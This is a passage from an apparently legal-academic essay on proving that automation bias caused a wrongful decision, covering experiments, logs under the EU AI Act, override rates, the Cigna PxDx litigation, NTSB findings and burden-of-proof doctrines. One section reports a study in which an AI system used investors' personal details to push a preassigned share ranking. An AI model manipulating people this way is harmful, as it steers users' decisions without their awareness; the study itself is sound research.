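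The original official's trust in the software is also difficult to reproduce. That official might have seen hundreds of correct scores before the wrong one. Dratsch and colleagues began their experiment with ten correct suggestions, which are a poor substitute for months of daily use. Officials from the same agency have that experience, but if a scandal followed the wrong scores, they may trust the software much less than the original official did because of what they have since read about it.

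Most of these gaps make participants more alert than the official was, so the experiment probably understates the effect of the wrong score. If the re-enactment shows a large effect anyway, the claimant can reasonably point out that the real effect was probably larger. If it shows no effect, the claimant can blame the artificial conditions, and the court will have learned little from an expensive experiment.

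### Why one rerun of the same official proves little

Showing the original official the file again with the correct score would be much cheaper. Even if the official had forgotten the case entirely and this time decided to continue the payments, that would not prove the wrong score caused the first decision, because people often reach different decisions on the same evidence.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on pairs of prints they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners did not know they had seen the prints before. They repeated about 90% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger or from different fingers. But when they had wrongly ruled out a match, they repeated the mistake only 30% of the time, and they repeated none of the four false matches.

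Someone who re-runs a decision because it was wrong should expect a better result even if removing the recommendation makes no difference, because some mistakes are due to chance. If those examiners had seen a faulty recommendation the first time and none the second, an investigator could easily have wrongly credited their improvement to its removal.

The same point applies to the benefits official. If the official finds the file so finely balanced that they would stop the payments half the time whichever score they saw, there is a 50% chance that they will keep paying on the rerun, although the score has no effect on them. If the correct score instead lowers their chance of stopping the payments from 50% to 30%, there is a 70% chance that they will keep paying. Continued payments on the rerun are therefore only 1.4 times as likely if the score matters as if it doesn't.

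Some professional judgements vary even more. *(De)Noise* (2024) cites research in which pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, and the two sets of assessments had a correlation of only 0.61, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. In *Can we trust naked eye assessments of the capillary refill test*, 15 doctors watched films of a test of children's blood circulation and estimated the result in seconds. Without the doctors' knowledge, three of the films appeared twice. Depending on the film, only 13% to 27% of the doctors gave the same estimate both times.

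Having the same official decide the case many times would average out variation in their decisions, but the official would soon recognise the file. A panel avoids this problem because each member decides only once, but its result describes the panel rather than the claimant's official. The result is most informative about that official when almost everyone on the panel makes the same decision.

The software side of the case is much easier to re-enact. A company that has kept the right version can run it on the same file, with the other person's wages removed, as many times as it likes. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) do something similar with language models in *Did the Model Use That?*. They give a model a question and a suggested answer, then withhold the suggestion and ask four more times. If the model first gave the suggested answer, they count the suggestion as influential when that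 answer appears at most once in the four reruns, and as making no difference when it appears three or four times. They leave cases where it appears twice unscored.

A language model's answers can vary at random, so one rerun is not enough. According to *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a paper on simulated clinical decisions by language models, if a model makes one ruling 90% of the time, three runs of the same case will all agree only 73% of the time. A researcher can run the model more times, since a saved copy has no memory of the earlier runs. The official's decision can't be repeated in this way, because the official remembers the case and may since have read the letter from the claimant's lawyer.

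### Standardised tests of automation bias

Testing the official's general tendency to over-rely on software would avoid the need to re-enact the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that standardised tests could one day lower the cost of proof. Psychologists might develop a fixed set of cases, some with wrong recommendations, and count how many of the wrong ones a person accepts. Most of the cost would come from developing the test, and each later use might take only an hour or two.

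The nearest existing model is the Implicit Association Test, which researchers use to look for unconscious associations, for example between a racial group and unpleasant things. It measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, on the assumption that they sort faster when a pairing matches an association they already have. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychologists still disagree about how well the results predict behavior, which could reduce their value as evidence in court.

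A test of automation bias could avoid part of that problem by counting how often an official accepts wrong scores, which is closer to the disputed conduct than how quickly they sort words. But an official's attention changes with tiredness and workload, so a result from a quiet room may be weak evidence of how they handle the 30th file on a Friday afternoon. An official who takes the test because of a lawsuit also has a strong reason to be more careful than usual.

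Even a reliable test would leave it uncertain whether automation bias caused the individual decision. Suppose the official accepts 12 of 20 wrong scores in the test and a typical colleague accepts 8. The official is more prone to over-reliance, but still rejects 8 of the wrong scores, and the colleague also accepts 40% of them. The result would be better evidence against an agency that had tested its officials beforehand and gave this one a full caseload anyway.

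## What records, patterns and the decision-maker's own account can show

Most claimants will never be able to pay for a re-enactment, so they have to rely on existing evidence: the records of the decision, the agency's decisions in other cases, and the official's own account of what happened. An expert may help the court interpret this evidence.

### Records of the decision

Three articles of the AI Act should produce some of this evidence once the duties for high-risk systems apply. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation, including how accurate the system should be for particular groups of people. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer on the system's accuracy, oversight measures and how to collect and interpret the logs. Laux and Ruschemeier consider these documents crucial because an expert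 could use them to see what officials had learned about automation bias and could check the timestamps of their decisions for lapses of attention.

In the benefits claimant's case, the technical documentation might show that the software company knew its product mixed up people with the same name. The instructions might have required the agency to compare names before acting on a high score. Either would be good evidence of a breach of duty, but neither would show what this official did on the day.

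The logs come closer, though Article 12 leaves their content mostly open. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. A fraud-scoring system might log only that it produced a score of 92 at 10:05. The agency's own case-management system is more likely to show whether the official then opened the payslips, though it may not either. The Act also lets a deployer delete the system's logs after six months unless other law requires longer, and a claimant who tries an internal appeal first could easily take that long to reach a court. None of the three articles gives the claimant a right to see the records.

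Suppose the claimant does obtain them. The agency's lawyers will have an innocent explanation for most entries.

| Record | What it shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The official opened the score and stopped the payments within ten seconds | The official checked nothing in between | The official had read the file the day before |
| The official never opened the payslips | The electronic copies played no part in the decision | The official had paper copies |
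| The official opened the payslips for 40 seconds | The payslips were on the screen | The official was looking for another document |
| The decision letter cites a high risk score | The score was one of the stated reasons | The software adds that sentence to every letter |

The order of events can reveal more than how long they took. Suppose that at 10:02 the official saved a draft letter continuing the payments, at 10:05 opened the score, and at 10:07 sent a letter stopping the payments. The draft records what the official was inclined to do without the score, and such a record is almost never available. The agency could still reply that the draft was a template, or that the official noticed the unexplained deposit at 10:06.

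### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

An American lawsuit shows how much a claimant can prove with timestamps. The health insurer Cigna's PxDx process compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna does not accept. Company doctors then sign the denials in batches. ProPublica, which examined internal documents with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that 50 denials took "all of 10 seconds".

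The figure therefore comes from company documents that journalists saw, and in court it is still an allegation. Cigna (2025) denied the figure in its answer to the complaint, and also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) signed by both sides that month. Two patients remained as named plaintiffs, and they proposed to ask the court in late October to let them sue on behalf of a class. The trial was set for 30 November 2027.

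If Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, that would mean that, for nearly all the patients, no doctor had reviewed their claim in any ordinary sense. Cigna's lawyers can still point out that the figure is an average. A batch of 500 denials would take ten minutes at that rate, and a doctor could in theory have spent all ten on one patient's file. That is far-fetched, and a log of which files the doctor opened would settle it.

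The speed of the denials would not show that a review would have led Cigna to pay. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge took the patients' allegations as true for most purposes but still dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He let another claim continue because the plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and he rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The speed of the denials can prove that claim because the alleged promise was about who would decide.

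Three of the original six patients failed at an earlier step. A medical officer at Cigna swore that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence, so the judge found that PxDx had not handled their claims. A claimant may need the defendant's records even to prove that the software was involved.

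One patient's experience suggests what a real review might have changed. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, told ProPublica that Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal, on the ground that van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The result of a review therefore depended on who did it. Even the second Cigna doctor's review is imperfect evidence of what the first would have decided after reading the file, because the second doctor knew about the first refusal and may have been influenced by it.

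Evidence of haste is more useful to a claimant who complains only that the score was wrong. Suppose the benefits official spends five seconds on every file, stops the payments whenever the score is above 80 and continues them whenever it is below. If the correct score was 40, the claimant can argue convincingly that it would have changed the decision, because the official evidently considered nothing else. The same log is much less useful to a claimant who has to show that an unbiased official would have kept paying, because it doesn't show what an official who read the payslips would have decided.

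### Patterns across many decisions

That argument depends on how the official treated other files as well as this one. The usual measure of such a pattern is the override rate, the share of cases in which people depart from the system's recommendation.

In Spain, for example, police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence is likely to suffer more of it. Officers ask the victim a set of questions and enter the answers, and the software produces a risk level that helps determine her protection. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the same figure to a 2014 study, so it predates the major overhaul of the programme reported in The New York Times' *Spain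 overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

A 95% agreement rate does not prove that officers defer to the system, even though the police train them to overrule it when the evidence calls for it. Officers who checked every case carefully would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was right 95% of the time. Officers also enter the answers used to calculate the score, so their own judgement may have affected it before they saw it. AlgorithmWatch mentions only that officers can raise a score by hand. If they cannot lower one, their agreement with high scores is not evidence of deference.

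An investigator can tell deference from justified agreement by looking only at the scores that were wrong. Suppose two benefits offices each receive 1,000 scores, of which 60 are wrong, and each overrides 50.

| | Wrong scores overridden | Correct scores overridden | Agreement with all scores | Agreement with wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 40 of 60 | 10 of 940 | 95% | 33% |
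| Second office | 3 of 60 | 47 of 940 | 95% | 95% |

The first office catches most of the errors. The second overrides wrong and correct scores equally often, so its overrides are no better than random at catching errors. If the files contained evidence of the errors, the second office has a serious oversight problem that the overall override rate doesn't show.

It is hard to tell which VioGén scores were wrong. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that about 14% of women with a low score and 8% of those with a negligible score later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had one of those two scores. Some women will be harmed even when a low score is accurate, so an officer who agreed with a low score before further harm occurred may have agreed with a reasonable estimate.

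The 55 deaths are weak evidence that the scores were useless. VioGén had put 83% of active cases in the lowest-risk categories, so if the scores meant nothing, roughly 83% of the women killed should have come from those categories, but only 56% did. The comparison is crude because the killings and the active cases come from different periods, and because women with higher scores should have received more protection. Still, it shows why a court should ask how common a score was before drawing conclusions from how often it preceded a death. None of these figures shows how often an officer assessing the woman without the software would have given her more protection.

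Software faults provide much better lists of known errors. Once the company admits that its product mixed up people with the same name, it can identify everyone affected, and the agency can look up what its officials did in each case. A regulator could also create known errors by planting test files.

The mix-up may provide a natural experiment. Whether a claimant shares a name with someone who earns more is largely a matter of luck and has little to do with anything the official should consider. Suppose officials stopped the payments of 120 out of 200 affected claimants (60%), but only 10% of similar claimants whose wage records were correct. For an affected claimant who lost their payments, the probability of necessity is then at least (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.60, or 83%. Unlike laboratory data, these data come from decisions officials made at their ordinary speed in real cases, and they cost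 almost nothing to collect.

The agency could best reply that names are not distributed at random. Some surnames are much more common in particular ethnic communities, and officials may treat claimants from those communities differently whatever their score. The claimant's expert would then have to compare people from the same community, which leaves fewer cases and gives a less certain answer.

Claimants rarely get this far because they rarely get the data. Kazim and Tomlinson name three conditions: the government must collect data on its decisions, the data must be detailed enough to examine for automation bias, and they must be public. They describe all this as "far from a given". An annual total of overrides would not meet the second condition, because it would not distinguish the two offices in the table. An expert needs each score, each decision and the reason for any departure, and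 preferably a way to tell which official was responsible. Kazim and Tomlinson also expect harmful automation bias to be a subtle habit that develops over time, so a claimant may need several years of data to notice it.

Officials are unlikely to make up for this by admitting that the computer decided. Kazim and Tomlinson think such admissions will be rare.

### The official's own account

Courts sometimes ask decision-makers whether the software made a difference. The best-known example is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge had a report with scores from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, and ruled out probation. His reasons included the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision, and risk assessment tools suggesting that Loomis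 was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

Loomis challenged the use of risk scores in his sentencing. At a later hearing, the judge said he had used them to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on that account when it upheld the sentence.

The judge's two statements are compatible, since his other reasons may have been enough on their own. But he made the second after Loomis had objected, when a different answer would have put the sentence at risk. Nobody could test it either, since he had not written down a provisional sentence before he saw the scores. The second statement may well have been honest, but it is weak evidence of what he would have done without the scores.

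Psychologists have long doubted that people can answer such questions reliably. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

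More recent research on AI advice is less discouraging. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical shares, discuss them with an AI system and rank them again. The system argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half of the participants, it also connected its arguments to details of their lives, such as job, income and age, but gave the same recommendation and the same evidence about the companies.

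Of the participants who received these personal arguments, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. Those who received them did not rate the system as noticeably more correct, intelligent or trustworthy than the others did, but they reported feeling more influenced by it, averaging 5.2 on a seven-point scale against 4.5.

Advice can influence people without raising their opinion of its source. The participants who disagreed most with the system at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, though they also had more room to move, and they were more inclined to think the ranking wrong. An official's testimony that "I never thought much of those scores" is therefore weak evidence that the scores did not influence the decision. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, reached a similar conclusion from a review of research on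 AI in government. Some officials used algorithms they had misgivings about, and others did not use algorithms they trusted.

On average, however, participants' sense of having been influenced pointed in the right direction. That gives some support to an official who says the score affected the decision, but less to one who denies it, because an average cannot show that each person who felt no influence was right. The experiment also made influence unusually easy to notice, because participants had recorded their first ranking and the screen displayed it beside the system's ranking throughout the conversation. The benefits official saw the score before forming any view, so had no earlier answer to compare with the final one.

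Section 5D of the Civil Liability Act 2002 in New South Wales, Australia, reflects similar doubts. It applies when a court must decide what an injured person would have done if the defendant had not been negligent. A typical claimant is a patient who says she would have refused an operation if the surgeon had warned her of the risk. The court must decide what this particular patient would have done, but it cannot admit her own statement on that question, made after the injury, unless the statement goes against her interest. It has to rely on other evidence, such as how cautious she had been about earlier treatment.

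The rule would not exclude the benefits official's statement, because the official is not the person who suffered the harm. This limit seems odd, because the official, like that person, knows how the case turned out and has something to lose. A court that excludes a patient's "I would have refused" should at least be cautious about an official's "I would have stopped the payments anyway."

The exception for statements against interest is worth borrowing, but whether a statement is against the official's interest depends on who is being sued. If the claimant sues the agency, an official who admits "I would have kept paying if the score had been lower" is harming their employer and perhaps their own career, so the court has reason to believe them. If the claimant sues the software company, the same statement shifts blame away from the official, and the company's lawyers will say so.

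Asking the official what happened is usually more productive than asking what would have happened. The official may remember whether the payslips were in the file, how long the queue was, and what they normally did with a score above 90. The court can compare those answers with the logs. If the official testifies to having read the payslips but the system has no record of anyone opening them, the court has reason to doubt that the payslips informed the decision and that the official is a reliable witness.

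### Expert review of the working conditions

Laux and Ruschemeier think the practical way to prove automation bias is for an expert to review the conditions in which the overseer worked. The expert would compare the overseer's training, workload, screen and available time with what psychologists know about the causes of over-reliance, rather than try to work out what the overseer was thinking.

Kazim and Tomlinson summarise research that an expert could use for this. People are more likely to over-rely on a system when several tasks compete for their attention, or when a single task is complex or its output is hard to verify. Heavy demands can lead even someone who has little trust in the system to over-rely on it, which is another reason to give little weight to an official's professed scepticism. People seem to check more carefully when missing a problem would have serious consequences.

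A benefits office with 15 minutes for each file, a prominent red score and payslips hidden behind three menus would do badly in such a review, and the expert could fairly say that over-reliance was likely. That may be enough for a regulator who has to prove that the agency supported its overseers poorly.

Expert evidence that an official's working conditions encourage automation bias falls well short of proving that the official over-relied on the system in a particular decision. The agency's lawyers would also have good grounds to challenge it. Some of the research that Kazim and Tomlinson cite finds that too little work can also increase automation bias, because people stop concentrating, so an expert could blame a heavy workload in one case and a light one in the next. To be persuasive, the expert should be able to say what working conditions would have counted against a finding of bias,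 ideally before seeing the official's records.

Judges may find it hard to choose between experts on a question this unsettled. Laux and Ruschemeier report that the EU's Court of Justice is reluctant to establish facts itself and relies heavily on what the parties submit. Where the science was uncertain, the court has looked at the experts' credentials, their field, and whether they worked for public or private institutions. Those criteria would favour a university psychologist over a consultant to the software company, and would also favour whichever party can afford the better-qualified expert. A person who is behind on the rent is unlikely to be that party.

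### What accident investigators find

American accident investigators already make findings of over-reliance on automation, without laboratory tests of the people involved. Two investigations by the NTSB show how.

In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its GPS antenna had come loose soon after it left Bermuda. The navigation system began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and the autopilot steered by those estimates for more than a day. A second, independent navigation system on the bridge had the right position. The officers plotted the GPS position regularly but did not compare it properly with the other system, and they missed further signs as they approached the coast. The NTSB included the officers' overreliance on the bridge system's automated features in the probable cause, along with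 poor training and the system's design.

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's data showed that Autopilot had been steering for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The lorry would have been visible for at least ten seconds, but the driver did not brake. The NTSB found that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the car driver had been inattentive "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also blamed the car's design, which let him stop paying attention for so long.

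In both investigations, the evidence of over-reliance came mostly from what people did before the accident. A driver might miss a lorry because of a moment's distraction, but if the driver had hardly touched the wheel for 37 minutes, habitual reliance on the software is a much better explanation. Such evidence partly answers Laux and Ruschemeier's point that one decision rarely proves bias. For the benefits official, the equivalent would be logs from several months of earlier files, which might show that the official almost never opened the payslips when the score was high but usually did when there was no score.

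A court could not simply adopt the NTSB's conclusions, even in a case about the same accident. The board's investigations have no opposing parties and do not determine liability. American law also bars the use of its accident reports in claims for damages, although the investigators' factual reports are generally admissible. The claimant's expert would have to present the data and defend the inference under cross-examination. On the evidence from the *Royal Majesty* or the Tesla, an expert could probably persuade a court that over-reliance was more likely than not.

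Causation is also easier to prove in these accidents than in a benefits office. An officer who learns that the ship is heading for a shoal will turn, and a driver who sees a lorry across the road will brake, so the only real question is whether there was time. Some benefits cases are similar. If the payslips plainly contradict the recorded income, evidence that the official didn't read them because of over-reliance would nearly prove that over-reliance cost the claimant the money. But if the file contained only the unexplained deposit, the same expert could convince the court that the official had stopped checking and still be unable to say whether a check would have saved the payments.

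## Who must prove the link, and when it can be presumed

Even if no expert can say whether a check would have saved the payments, the court still has to decide the case, and the party with the burden of proof loses. Moving the burden changes which party that is, but the but-for question stays the same.

The table applies both rules to four pairs of error rates, in a court that asks what is more likely than not.

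| Errors with the faulty recommendation | Errors without it | Probability of necessity | Claimant must prove the link | Defendant must disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 37% | 52% to 83% | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |
| 50% | 30% | 40% to 100% | Claimant loses | Claimant wins |
| 37% | 37% | 0% to 100% | Claimant loses | Claimant wins |
| 90% | 80% | 11% to 22% | Claimant loses | Claimant loses |

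The outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof whenever the range of possible probabilities of causation includes 50%. Placing the burden on the defendant is uncomfortable when the error rate is 37% with or without the faulty recommendation, because the defendant loses even though the recommendation did no measurable harm. To win, the defendant would have to prove monotonicity, the assumption that faulty recommendations never prevent an error. The same proof would win the case if the error rate were 50% with the faulty recommendation and 30% without it.

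### Arguments for and against moving the burden

One argument for moving the burden of proof to the agency is that the agency controls the evidence. It keeps the logs, and it chose a workflow in which officials see the score before they read the file. It could have asked officials to write down a provisional decision first, which might take a minute per file. The claimant had no way to create that record. If the agency loses when the evidence is missing, it has a reason to start recording it.

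Another argument for presuming the link is that the people protected by the duty to oversee the software can otherwise rarely enforce it. An agency that skips the training saves money and pays no damages, because hardly anyone can prove what a trained official would have decided. The European Commission made a similar argument for its AI Liability Directive. It warned that high up-front costs could deter victims from claiming, and said that effective liability rules give companies a financial reason to comply with safety rules.

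The agency's lawyers can reply that they would face the same difficulty as the claimant, because they would have to prove that the official would have stopped the payments even after seeing the correct score. They can call the official as a witness, but "I would have done it anyway" is weak evidence whichever side relies on it. For decisions already made, the agency may be unable to disprove the link even when there was none. This objection is much weaker for future decisions, because the agency can start recording provisional decisions now.

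Moving the burden also makes some defendants pay for harm they did not cause. Suppose wrong scores caused 40 of 100 losses, but nobody can prove that figure or identify the 40 people. If claimants bear the burden, those 40 wrongly lose, and if the agency bears it, the other 60 wrongly win. Moving the burden is then worthwhile only if wrongly refusing compensation is more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly awarding it. That is easier to accept when a tenant faces eviction and the defendant is a large company than when the damages come out of the budget for other people's benefits.

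Officials may also override good advice to protect the agency. People who wrongly lose their benefits may sue, but nobody sues because the agency paid a fraudster. Suppose 60 of 1,000 scores are wrong and officials, unable to tell which, override an extra 100 to be safe. On average, they will correct 6 wrong scores and reject 94 correct ones.

It is better to shift the burden of proof to the agency only after the claimant has proved a breach of the oversight duty, such as a lack of training, than to shift it whenever an official follows a wrong score. Under the second rule, the agency could protect itself by encouraging officials to override scores, whereas under the first it can do so by training them.

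A full reversal of the burden of proof requires the defendant to disprove the link from the start, whereas a rebuttable presumption applies only after the claimant has proved something else. The Commission's consultation drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported measures on the burden of proof, while businesses cautioned against shifting it completely. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions, saying that a full reversal might hamper innovation.

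### Danfoss and the opaque pay system

Courts have shifted the burden of proof for centuries without a law on AI. A well-known European example is a 1989 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) about wages at the Danish company Danfoss. *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, by the Czech government's office (Úřad vlády ČR), summarizes the case.

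Danfoss paid individual supplements on top of basic wages, based on factors such as mobility, training and seniority. A union acting for two women showed that men in their wage groups earned more on average. It could not show the reason, because an employee could not find out why her pay differed from that of a man doing the same work.

The court held that where a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", the employer must prove that its practice is not discriminatory. The worker first has to show, for a relatively large number of employees, that women earn less on average than men. The court reasoned that an employee facing such a system cannot prove more than an average difference, so requiring more would deprive her of effective legal protection. According to Brightmine's *Equal pay 2*, a guide for employers, the rule from a later case, *Enderby*, is more general: once a woman establishes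 a prima facie case of pay discrimination, the burden shifts to her employer.

The employer can still win. The court allowed Danfoss to justify rewarding adaptability to varying hours and places of work by showing that it mattered for the employee's specific tasks. But Danfoss could not use "mobility" as a justification if it meant the quality of someone's work and women systematically received less for it, because the court found it inconceivable that women's work would be generally worse.

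The reasoning applies most naturally to the benefits agency if its decisions appear discriminatory. Suppose officials stop payments to foreign nationals far more often than to comparable citizens, and the agency cannot explain individual decisions. A court following *Danfoss* would require the agency to show that nationality was not the reason, so the agency could no longer win just because nobody knows what its officials were thinking.

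*Danfoss* concerned equal pay, so a claimant whose only complaint is the name mix-up would need to argue that the rule applies by analogy. The analogy is reasonable if people affected by the mix-up lost their payments far more often than similar claimants, because that pattern is at least as striking as a difference in average wages.

Two practical obstacles remain, however. The union had wage figures for a large group, but a benefits claimant will seldom have anything similar. The agency might also escape by keeping a few uninformative logs and arguing that its system is not *totally* opaque. A court could prevent that by asking whether anyone could use the records to check the reasons for a decision.

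### Altrip and the defective assessment

In pay cases, the missing fact is why the employer treated someone differently. The CJEU's *Gemeinde Altrip, Gebrüder Hört GbR, Willi Schneider v Land Rheinland-Pfalz* (2013) is closer to the but-for question, because the authority might have reached the same decision without the defect in its procedure.

The German state of Rhineland-Palatinate approved a flood retention scheme on former Rhine floodplain. The municipality of Altrip and other owners or tenants of affected land argued that the environmental impact assessment was inadequate. Under German case law, they had to prove that the authority might have decided differently if the assessment had been adequate.

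The court accepted that a national court may reject a claim based on a defect that made no difference. But it held that applicants could not be required to prove that a defect did make a difference, because the complexity of the procedures and the technical nature of the assessments could make this excessively difficult. The national court must instead rely on evidence from the developer or the authorities and on the case file. It must also consider how serious the defect was and whether it deprived the public of a guarantee of information and participation.

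One passage in the English text seems to undo much of this, because it lets a court reject the claim if it is "conceivable" that the decision would have been the same. Read alone, that would let almost every authority win. An earlier passage in the judgment is stricter. To reject the claim, a national court must be able to conclude that the decision would not have been different. *Materiality in environmental judicial review* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) treats the earlier passage as the important one, and that passage fits the rest of the reasoning much better.

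Suppose the benefits agency had a duty to let claimants comment before it stopped their payments, and ignored it because the score was so high. Under the *Altrip* approach, the claimant would not have to prove that a comment would have changed the official's mind. The court would read the file and the agency's evidence. If it still could not tell, it would treat the defect as one that might have affected the decision. The court would give less weight to a missing log entry than to the loss of any real human check.

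The ruling does not apply directly to the AI Act. It interprets a directive on environmental assessments whose aims include wide access to justice, and the AI Act's oversight articles contain no similar right to challenge a decision. But the court also relied on a more general principle, that national procedure must not make rights under EU law practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise. To use that principle, the benefits claimant would first have to identify a right under EU law that the agency had infringed.

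### The "highly likely" rule in England and Wales

Section 31(2A) of the *Senior Courts Act 1981*, added in 2015, deals with the same problem when the High Court reviews a public decision. The court must refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the conduct complained of. It can make an exception only for reasons of exceptional public interest.

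Before 2015, a court could refuse a remedy on this ground only if the outcome would inevitably have been the same, so the amendment helps public bodies. When ministers were considering such a change, UK Human Rights Blog warned that a stricter test might make environmental claims excessively difficult and so conflict with *Altrip*.

The courts have kept the test demanding. The Court of Appeal's 2025 *Bradbury CA Judgment* concerned a planning committee that approved two farm buildings without having the final environmental assessments, which an officer signed off later that day. The assessments recommended the same conditions that the committee had already imposed, so the court found it highly likely that having them earlier would have made no difference.

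The court also said that judges should not "try and predict what the public authority might have done", even though the statute plainly requires them to consider a counterfactual. The facts help to explain this apparent contradiction. The judges could compare the committee's decision with the recommendations in the missing documents, so they did not have to guess how its members would have weighed something new. The court added that the test is unlikely to be satisfied if a court cannot tell what the authority would have decided.

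*Cava Bien*, an earlier case discussed in the judgment, is closer to the benefits example. A council refused relief from business rates because it mistakenly believed that the properties were unoccupied. The court could not be sure how the council would have approached the applications without that mistake, so section 31(2A) did not prevent a remedy. The benefits official also acted on a mistake, believing that the claimant had earned another person's wages.

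The agency will probably rely on the unexplained deposit. That argument is good if the official noted on the day that the deposit alone justified stopping the payments. But if the official never reached that page, the agency is asking the judge to make a decision that no official has made. The Court of Appeal rejected this approach in *Hippolyte*, a 2025 case about an application to stay in the UK under the Windrush scheme, which serves people who came from Commonwealth countries decades ago and their families. The Home Secretary had never considered whether to waive one of the scheme's requirements, and she filed no evidence about what she would have decided. The first judge still thought she would very probably have refused. *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, by the barrister Jackson, describes the Court of Appeal's ruling as the first in which an appeal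 court reversed a refusal of relief on this ground.

The statute does not say who bears the burden of proof, but the cases leave the public body to produce the evidence. Green and Rowlands (2026), in *Making a difference*, a presentation for other lawyers, advise defendants to give the court a witness statement that explains fully, accurately and clearly how they made the decision. In *Greenfields*, about planning permission for 473 houses, the council's evidence fell far short. In a 2026 case about the closure of an adult education centre in Bromley, the council had explained its reasoning fully, and the judge was satisfied that nothing people could have said in a consultation would have changed the outcome.

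A claimant who wins usually gets only a fresh decision. Ms Hippolyte's victory did not entitle her to stay in the UK, and the benefits agency could stop the payments again after reading about the deposit. If the court is wrong about what would have happened, the usual result is that an official has to look at the file again. This makes resolving doubt in the claimant's favour easier to defend here than in a claim for damages.

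### The American presumption that people heed warnings

American courts have developed a presumption about whether anyone would have acted on a warning that the manufacturer failed to give, a question that comes up in many damages claims. The injured person will naturally say that someone would have. Often no better evidence exists, and sometimes the person has died.

The presumption grew out of a comment in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law from the 1960s. Under that comment, a seller who gives a warning may reasonably assume that people will read and heed it. In *Technical Chemical Co. v. Jacobs* (1972), the Supreme Court of Texas used this assumption against sellers who gave no adequate warning. A court may presume that the user would have heeded an adequate warning, and the seller can try to prove otherwise. Only some other states have adopted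 the presumption.

In *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993), a case about asbestos at work, New Jersey's highest court defended the presumption mainly as a policy that encourages manufacturers to give adequate warnings. That is a more honest defence than claiming that people usually obey warnings.

Suppose the software company ignored its duty under the AI Act to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and the claimant sues over the missing warning. An American-style presumption would let the court assume that the official would have heeded a notice such as "Check the payslips before relying on this score." The company would then have to show that the official would have ignored it, perhaps with logs of how the official responded to other notices on the same screen.

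Heeding a warning is harder to define when the warning is about the official's own habits. A person heeds "Do not mix with bleach" by keeping two bottles apart, but an official who heeds "You may rely too much on this score" might open the payslips, or might think about the warning for a moment and stop the payments anyway.

The same ambiguity arises in American drug cases, because manufacturers usually warn the doctor rather than the patient. In *Thomas v. Hoffman-LaRoche* (1992), a federal appeal court held that the presumption, if it applied, would mean only that the doctor would have taken the extra risk into account. The patient would still have to prove that the doctor would not have prescribed the drug. On that reading, the presumption would be of little help to the benefits claimant. The court would presume that the official would have taken automation bias into account, but the claimant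 would still have to prove that this would have saved the payments.

The stronger presumption, that the official would have opened the payslips, is much more useful, but experiments give it little support. Neither Gaudeul and colleagues' warning about discrimination nor the Pakistani doctors' training stopped people from following faulty advice. A court could still adopt this presumption to encourage better warnings, as long as it admits that this is the reason.

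Even then, the claimant would have to show that opening the payslips would have changed the decision, because a heeding presumption does not cover that step.

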